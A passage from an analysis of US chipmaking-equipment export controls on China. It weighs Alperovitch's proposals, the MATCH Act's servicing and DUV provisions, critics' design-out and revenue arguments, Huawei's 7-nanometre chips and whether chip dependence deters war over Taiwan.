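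Alperovitch returned to the subject in 2026, calling the danger that China might withhold foundational chips a "semiconductor Strait of Hormuz", after the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil leaves. He cited Chinese targets of 80% of the domestic market and 56% of the world market by 2030, and said that even coming close to them would give China coercive power.

To counter this danger, he proposed component tariffs, which would tax Chinese chips inside finished products, and a monitoring system to give early warning of overcapacity. He did not mention controls on older tools in that part of his testimony, although Silverado's 2023 report had recommended equipment controls alongside component tariffs two months earlier. The main evidence that he himself supports restricting older tools is his demand for DUV controls and his 2024 remark that he would sell China no chipmaking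 equipment at all.

His backstop is also in tension with Silverado's warning against acting alone. Extending American law to Dutch and Japanese machines would address the usual concern about unilateral controls, that foreign companies will replace American ones. But Washington would still be imposing the policy on its allies and on foreign companies that would lose sales. Silverado's plan for new markets addresses those losses, while Alperovitch's testimony only calls for incentives in general terms.

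### Keeping installed machines running

A ban on new sales leaves China with the machines it already has, which need constant servicing. Engineers calibrate them, replace worn parts, update the software and adjust the process when too many chips fail. Chinese fabs can stock spare parts or hire other repair companies, but TrendForce thinks outsiders would struggle to replace the original makers' precision components, proprietary software and process settings.

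Since October 2022, American companies and citizens have needed a licence to service chipmaking equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, though Americans employed by companies in friendly countries are now exempt. ASML and Tokyo Electron can therefore still maintain machines at fabs where Applied Materials or Lam Research would need an American licence, provided the Dutch or Japanese government allows it.

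In April 2024 the Biden administration tried to narrow this gap by urging the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before Dutch controls took effect that January, Lim reported. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, was due to join a delegation to the Netherlands the following week. Washington had also asked Japan to expand its equipment controls and was pressing South Korea to curb sales. The request to the Dutch did not end this servicing, and the Dutch government was still fighting American limits on ASML's service work in November 2026.

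Alperovitch's clearest known statement on the subject, from the same spring, is the first step of his Taiwan plan. Quartz paraphrased that step as denying China the ability to "purchase, maintain, and operate" American and allied equipment. Alperovitch did not say which machines or fabs he meant, or whether a maker could ever get permission for a repair. He did not mention servicing in his 2026 testimony, although the bill he endorsed there would restrict it.

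Other supporters of tight controls have made the detailed case. FDD Action (2026) argued that the MATCH Act could make Huawei's existing DUV machines obsolete within a few years by ending their servicing and restricting new purchases. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* treats the servicing clause as critical to the bill. TrendForce expects a slower effect, in which costs rise, stocks of spare parts grow and expansion is delayed before any production line stops. How quickly the machines would fail depends partly on how many parts Chinese fabs have stockpiled and how well Chinese engineers can improvise.

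### What the MATCH Act says

Alperovitch described the MATCH Act as "a strong step forward" and then said that "we need to extend controls to DUV lithography equipment as well". The bill introduced on 2 April, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), already covered all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next, and existing rules use it to separate more capable machines from less capable ones. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the lead sponsor's office, lists immersion DUV among the tools that no buyer in China could obtain, whether for advanced or legacy chips.

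He may have meant dry DUV machines, an older type with no water between the lens and the wafer. The bill as introduced did not name those. But he immediately cited Huawei's 7-nanometre chips as an example of what DUV can do, and immersion machines are the ones that matter for such chips, so he probably misdescribed the bill.

The bill follows the order he favours, trying diplomacy before compulsion. Officials would first list the equipment that China cannot make in quantity at a comparable standard, and the fabs that need special restrictions. They would then ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. If an ally had not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's equipment, either directly or by restricting the use of essential American components. Once the ally adopted matching rules, Washington could lift its controls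 on that country's exports.

For this purpose, the bill would give Washington authority over foreign machines made with American technology or software, machines with any controlled American content, and machines containing a chip presumed to come from American technology, software or equipment. Few modern chipmaking machines could fall outside all three categories. Existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate would be exempt from the countrywide controls.

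The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a revised text on 22 April and approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. The revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is softer than the original in several places.

| | Introduced on 2 April 2026 | Committee text of 22 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | All, whatever their performance | Covered through entries on the US control list |
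| Exports to restricted fabs | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Time for allies to match the rules | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |

Both texts define servicing broadly, to include installation, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance practice. The committee text is not entirely clear about how strict the licensing would be. Its main clause on servicing sets no policy of denial, but officials would later have to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the preceding item sets a presumption of denial for exports. A strict official could read the two items together and refuse to license most repairs.

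The revision also dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes this as a small concession, because BIS already restricts shipments of such tools to advanced fabs. It reports that the limits on immersion DUV survived in full. Alperovitch had asked for American fabs to get priority for scarce equipment, but neither House text includes this.

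ChinaTalk wrote that if the bill passed, no future administration could undo the controls on its own. But both House texts expire after five years, and officials could grant licences before then.

### The bill in December 2026

Senators Pete Ricketts (Republican) and Andy Kim (Democrat) led a companion bill in the Senate. By July supporters were trying to add the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress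 had not passed the final defence bill by 5 December, so the MATCH Act was not law.

The version that Faisal described gives allies 150 days, as the original bill did, but keeps the softer approach to servicing. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, but would not be banned outright from doing so. This would not stop China from maintaining its equipment unless the Commerce Department refused most applications.

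The Dutch government objected even to this prospect. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 27 November, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable". He said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

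## The case against the controls, and what the evidence shows

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making decisions for it. Other critics argue that the controls themselves do harm by pushing China to replace foreign chipmaking machines, costing American equipment makers the revenue that pays for research, and straining alliances. They also argue that the controls become less effective over time. These critics address the policy without naming Alperovitch.

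### The critics' case

Critics call the first effect "design-out", meaning that Chinese fabs plan their production so that they need no American machines. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich blame the breadth of the American rules, which go further than those of allies. They argue that Chinese fabs came to see American suppliers as unreliable and turned to toolmakers in China and third countries. American companies then lost sales in the world's largest market, which left them less money for research. Applied Materials, one of the companies affected, helped fund the study. Reinsch and colleagues still accept some controls, but they want Washington to limit new unilateral ones and consider incentives for allies to join shared ones, which is close to what Silverado recommended in 2023.

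The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members earn nearly all of the American chip industry's revenue, made a similar case to BIS in its comments on the October 2023 equipment rule. China bought 35% of the chips American companies sold in 2022. The association said that even foreign customers the rules did not affect were avoiding American parts, in case a later rule applied to them.

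It also argued that controls covering only the most advanced machines leave a Chinese competitor with a small market and little reason to invest heavily. Controls on less advanced machines give that competitor a much larger market, and it can use the profits and experience to develop more advanced machines. By this reasoning, the limits on older tools that Silverado proposed would help Chinese toolmakers more than the October 2022 rules did.

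Critics cite the Cold War to support their claims about allies and time. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies withheld military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc through an informal body called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a history co-written by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, describes how CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing and how enforcement suffered. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. In one case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it advanced milling machines, and American analysts later found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Washington's attempts to force its allies to comply caused political crises.

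Mastanduno and his co-author concede that CoCom may have helped. They cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But they think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it got. Chinese companies can make good use of such technology, so the authors expect controls on China to achieve less.

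Some people who favour controls accept part of this. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls under President Biden, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026) that their purpose would "degrade over time". On allies, Kilcrease's *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025) counts the 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands as a political success, because the three governments imposed joint controls aimed at one country in peacetime. Washington reached that agreement through persuasion. Alperovitch wants compulsion as a backstop, and the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests that the critics are right about what happens when Washington threatens it.

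### Do controls slow China or speed up its self-reliance?

The design-out argument assumes that China would try less hard to replace foreign machines if Washington did not restrict the trade. Gregory Allen disputes this in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), a study funded by the RAND Corporation. In 2015, three years before the first major American chip controls of this era, a Chinese government roadmap set targets for China to produce its own immersion DUV machines before 2025 and its own EUV machines before 2030. Allen also points out that China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines for making them, without American export controls to spur it on.

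Critics can also point to the early 2000s, when the United States tried to restrict China's access to fast processors. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* says one result was that China tried harder to build its own chip industry. Allen accepts that controls increase the desire for self-reliance. After Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology, although no significant controls yet applied to YMTC. But Allen argues that wanting to replace a machine does not make a company able to do so.

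The two sides also use very different figures for how much Chinese toolmakers have achieved. All of these are for 2023:

| Chinese toolmakers' share | What it measures | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|
| 47.25% | Tenders by Chinese foundries, January to August | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| 15% | Equipment sales in China, as estimated by Bernstein | Allen |
| 14% | Equipment sales in China | McGuire |
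| 9.6% | Equipment sales in China, by value | Allen |

The highest figure is misleading. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, traced it to a report by Huatai, a Chinese investment bank, and found that the figure was based on the number of machines rather than their value and covered only a few buyers. It left out the memory maker CXMT, and the only SMIC plant it included makes very mature chips.

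Fuller's data do show real gains. Chinese companies supplied 8.5% of the deposition machines that Chinese foundries bought in 2020 and 25% in the first ten months of 2022. Nearly all of that growth came before the October 2022 rules, so those rules cannot have caused it, though the earlier sanctions on Huawei and SMIC may have. The gains were mostly in machines for mature chips. McGuire (2025) testified to Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation first sold in 2004.

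The lost-revenue argument does not fit the record so far. According to Allen, revenue at the three largest American toolmakers grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. He thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling ahead of new controls, in which case some of those sales replaced later ones. By McGuire's figures, the three companies sold China more than $20 billion of tools in 2024, and every major toolmaker earned about 40% of its revenue there.

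The industry's objection is much stronger against the ban on all chipmaking equipment that Alperovitch wants than against the existing rules, because a full ban would put most of that 40% at risk. Allen replies that demand for machines follows the world's demand for chips, so fabs elsewhere would buy what Chinese fabs could not. ASML's finance chief told investors much the same in 2024. But this argument holds only if Chinese fabs do not make those chips with Chinese machines.

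Critics have better evidence that foreign competitors gained. According to a congressional investigation that McGuire cites, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue between 2022 and 2024 from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not sell to, while their total revenue from China rose by only 50%. American toolmakers also moved work abroad. Allen calculates that their sales to China were 1.6 times the value of equipment exports from the US in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Reinsch and colleagues see such losses as a reason to stop adding unilateral controls, while McGuire sees them as a reason to make allies adopt the same controls.

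### China's AI chips in 2026

China still makes very few AI chips compared with the United States and its partners. In June 2026, David Feith, a supporter of the controls, gave Congress an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It was that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the US figure of 6.89 million. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, who also want tighter controls, put China's capacity at 1% to 2% of that of the American-led industry.

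Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to the consultancy Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*. Xu Zhijun, a Huawei chairman, has said that American pressure made China's chip industry grow faster, as OKDiario's *Washington tried to slow China's chips* (2026) reported. However, Fedasiuk and Torres write that most of the roughly 800,000 AI processors Huawei shipped in 2025 used TSMC-made silicon that Huawei had stockpiled. The revenue therefore shows that Chinese customers will buy Huawei's chips, which matters for Nvidia, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese fabs can make.

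The year 2026 is a better test, because the stockpile is running out. Huawei's target for the year is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Even if each wafer produced only ten good dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion DUV machines China bought in 2024 could in theory process several million wafers a year at 7 nanometres. China already has enough lithography machines for Huawei to meet its target, so a ban on new sales could not prevent that. High-bandwidth memory, packaging and the share of dies that work are more likely to limit Huawei's production.

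Moving beyond 7 nanometres is harder. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the Chinese were "not stuck at 7nm". McGuire had testified five months earlier that they could not make anything better at scale. Both could be right, since a fab can make a better chip long before it can make it in large numbers. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20% of the chips SMIC makes with it may work.

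Chinese toolmakers are trying to remove the lithography bottleneck. SMIC has been testing whether a Chinese immersion DUV machine designed for 28-nanometre chips can make 7-nanometre ones. A Chinese EUV prototype has also been reported, and McGuire discussed it in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. A working prototype would be a serious advance, but mass-producing chips with it is a separate problem. Fuller noted in 2023 that China's leading lithography company had announced breakthroughs for years without putting a machine into a mass-production fab.

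McGuire argues that the controls have widened the gap between Chinese fabs and the leaders, which grew from two generations in 2019 to three in 2025. That period begins three years before the October 2022 rules, so part of the widening is due to the 2019 ban on EUV sales. The evidence is strongest that, without EUV and other advanced tools, China makes leading chips late, expensively and in small numbers. There is much weaker evidence that the controls have held back China's whole chip industry. China's share of mature chips is still growing, and McGuire cites a projection that it will reach 47% by 2027. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025) notes that CXMT helped raise China's share of the world memory market from almost nothing to 5% in five years.

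### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip

In August 2023 Huawei released a smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a chip that the American rules should have made very hard to produce. TSMC had stopped making such chips for Huawei in September 2020 because of American sanctions, and Huawei had reportedly used up its stock by late 2022. TechInsights, a research firm working with Bloomberg, took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made the chip at 7 nanometres.

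SMIC had made Huawei's 7-nanometer chip with repeated DUV exposures. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* (2023) explains that a machine might need three or four passes and that as few as 15% of the chips on a wafer might work. Republicans in Congress blamed BIS and called for a full blockade of Huawei and SMIC. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said there was no evidence that China could make the chips at scale. In April 2024, she called the chip "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*, 2024).

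Critics said the phone showed that the controls had failed, but Fuller argues that the government had barely applied them. A source close to American toolmakers told him that BIS was approving licences widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC ordered machines for its older fabs that only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use. Vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the Shanghai fab. One was next door to SMIC's Beijing fab.

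The October 2022 rules also contained a plain error. They were meant to control lithography machines that could print lines of 45 nanometres or finer, but in the formula for line width they set the process factor k at 0.35. For an immersion DUV machine that gives

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres,

which put the machines outside the control even though they can print lines of 38. BIS corrected its lithography controls in October 2023.

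SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips for Bitcoin mining by July 2022, three months before the rules, so Fuller goes too far in calling its ability to make the Huawei chip "a direct result of loose licensing". Loose licensing more plausibly explains how SMIC went from making a small run of simple chips to making enough complex ones for a popular phone.

The claim that stricter controls would have worked is hard to test, because supporters can blame any Chinese success on a loophole. YMTC is the closest comparison, since Fuller found that BIS treated it much more strictly than SMIC. Allen lists YMTC's field, flash memory, among those where controls reversed Chinese progress, though he does not know for how long. But in September 2023 the Chinese toolmaker AMEC claimed in marketing material that it would be able to supply 90% of the etching machines YMTC needed. AMEC may have exaggerated,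 but strict treatment seems to have set YMTC back and given a Chinese supplier an opportunity.

The history of CoCom also suggests that better officials may not be able to prevent gaps in the controls. Gaps tend to appear in any large system of controls because exporters want sales and allies have their own interests. A fair test of Alperovitch's policy has to allow for some of them.

### His forecasts

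In 2022 Alperovitch predicted that the rules would cripple China's chip industry and set it back perhaps a decade or more, because he expected them to "massively limit" its purchases of Western technology, as he told CyberScoop. In April 2026 he told Congress that nobody should have been surprised by Huawei's 7-nanometre chip. TSMC had made such chips with DUV in 2019, he said, and it was "inevitable that China would eventually figure it out".

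If the chip was inevitable, it was already inevitable when he made his forecast, because TSMC's example was three years old by then and Bloomberg had reported on SMIC's Bitcoin chips that July. He did not warn of it in the interview. His two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a badly damaged industry could still make a few expensive chips, but he conceded this weakness in the rules only in the later one.

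Alperovitch's forecast was least accurate on equipment purchases, as China's imports of chipmaking tools kept rising and reached a record in 2025. His word "cripple" was also wrong for mature chips and memory. It was closer to the truth for the most advanced chips, though nobody can check the decade he forecast until 2032. He sounded less confident by December 2025, when he said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Huawei's AI chips "will eventually catch up".

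The critics' early forecasts were no better. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), published three weeks before the October rules, predicted that overly zealous limits on older equipment would hurt American companies and might not do much damage to Chinese innovation. American toolmakers' sales in China then grew, and Chinese fabs fell further behind at the leading edge. However, the prediction was about limits on older equipment, and the rules that followed left most of that equipment unrestricted.

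### Does dependence deter war?

Alperovitch's argument about Taiwan relies on China continuing to depend on Western chips. If controls speed up China's self-reliance, they also weaken the deterrent. Huang's case for selling AI chips to China also rests on dependence, but Alperovitch dismisses it. "There is no addiction — chips aren't cocaine," he said on the ChinaTalk podcast in December 2025, four months before he ridiculed the idea to Congress.

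He gave ChinaTalk two reasons. The first is that large American companies such as Google and Amazon have moved much of their AI work from Nvidia's chips to their own. He said they could switch in months because switching mostly means rewriting software. The second is that China will pay for Huawei's chips whatever the United States does. He noted that Beijing planned to restrict imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect demand for Huawei's chips. He thought Chinese companies would switch to Huawei's chips "in days or weeks" once they were good enough.

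Alperovitch's two positions are consistent if chips are considered separately from the machines that make them. Huang hopes to make customers dependent by selling them chips they grow used to, but they can switch as soon as a good substitute exists. Alperovitch wants to prevent a substitute by withholding the machines, because a country that cannot make its own chips has to keep buying them. The machines are much harder to replace than chips. According to McGuire, ASML's chief executive has said that China needs 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced ones.

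Alperovitch can oppose selling chipmaking machines to China and mock the idea of addiction, yet still count on China's dependence, without contradicting himself. China does depend on imported chips, spending $385 billion on them in 2024, more than it spent on oil.

However, China is becoming less dependent on foreign suppliers for the chips that matter most to Alperovitch's argument. He would withhold AI chips, so the deterrent has to come from the ordinary chips he was willing to sell in 2024. China is learning to make those fastest, often with older foreign machines it already owns. Beijing's limits on the H200 support his reply to Huang, but they also weaken his case for deterrence. A government that turns away better foreign chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to keep relying on foreign suppliers for ordinary ones if it can avoid it.

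Tighter controls on older machines would slow this down, which is a reason for him to want them, but if they also cut off servicing, the United States and its allies would lose leverage. Immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, Fedasiuk and Torres write, and ASML often provides it on site. The allies can threaten to withdraw that maintenance after an invasion, which would affect the fabs China relies on to replace imports. They could not make that threat later if they cut off servicing now, as the strictest version of the MATCH Act would have done at restricted fabs. However, waiting would let China make more chips and stock more spare parts.

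None of these figures can show how much weight Xi would give chips in deciding whether to go to war. Alperovitch called dependence "a critical component of deterrence" in 2022, but in the same interview he said whether China invaded was "mostly in Taiwanese hands". He thought Taiwan could make an invasion impossible by conscripting and properly training its people.
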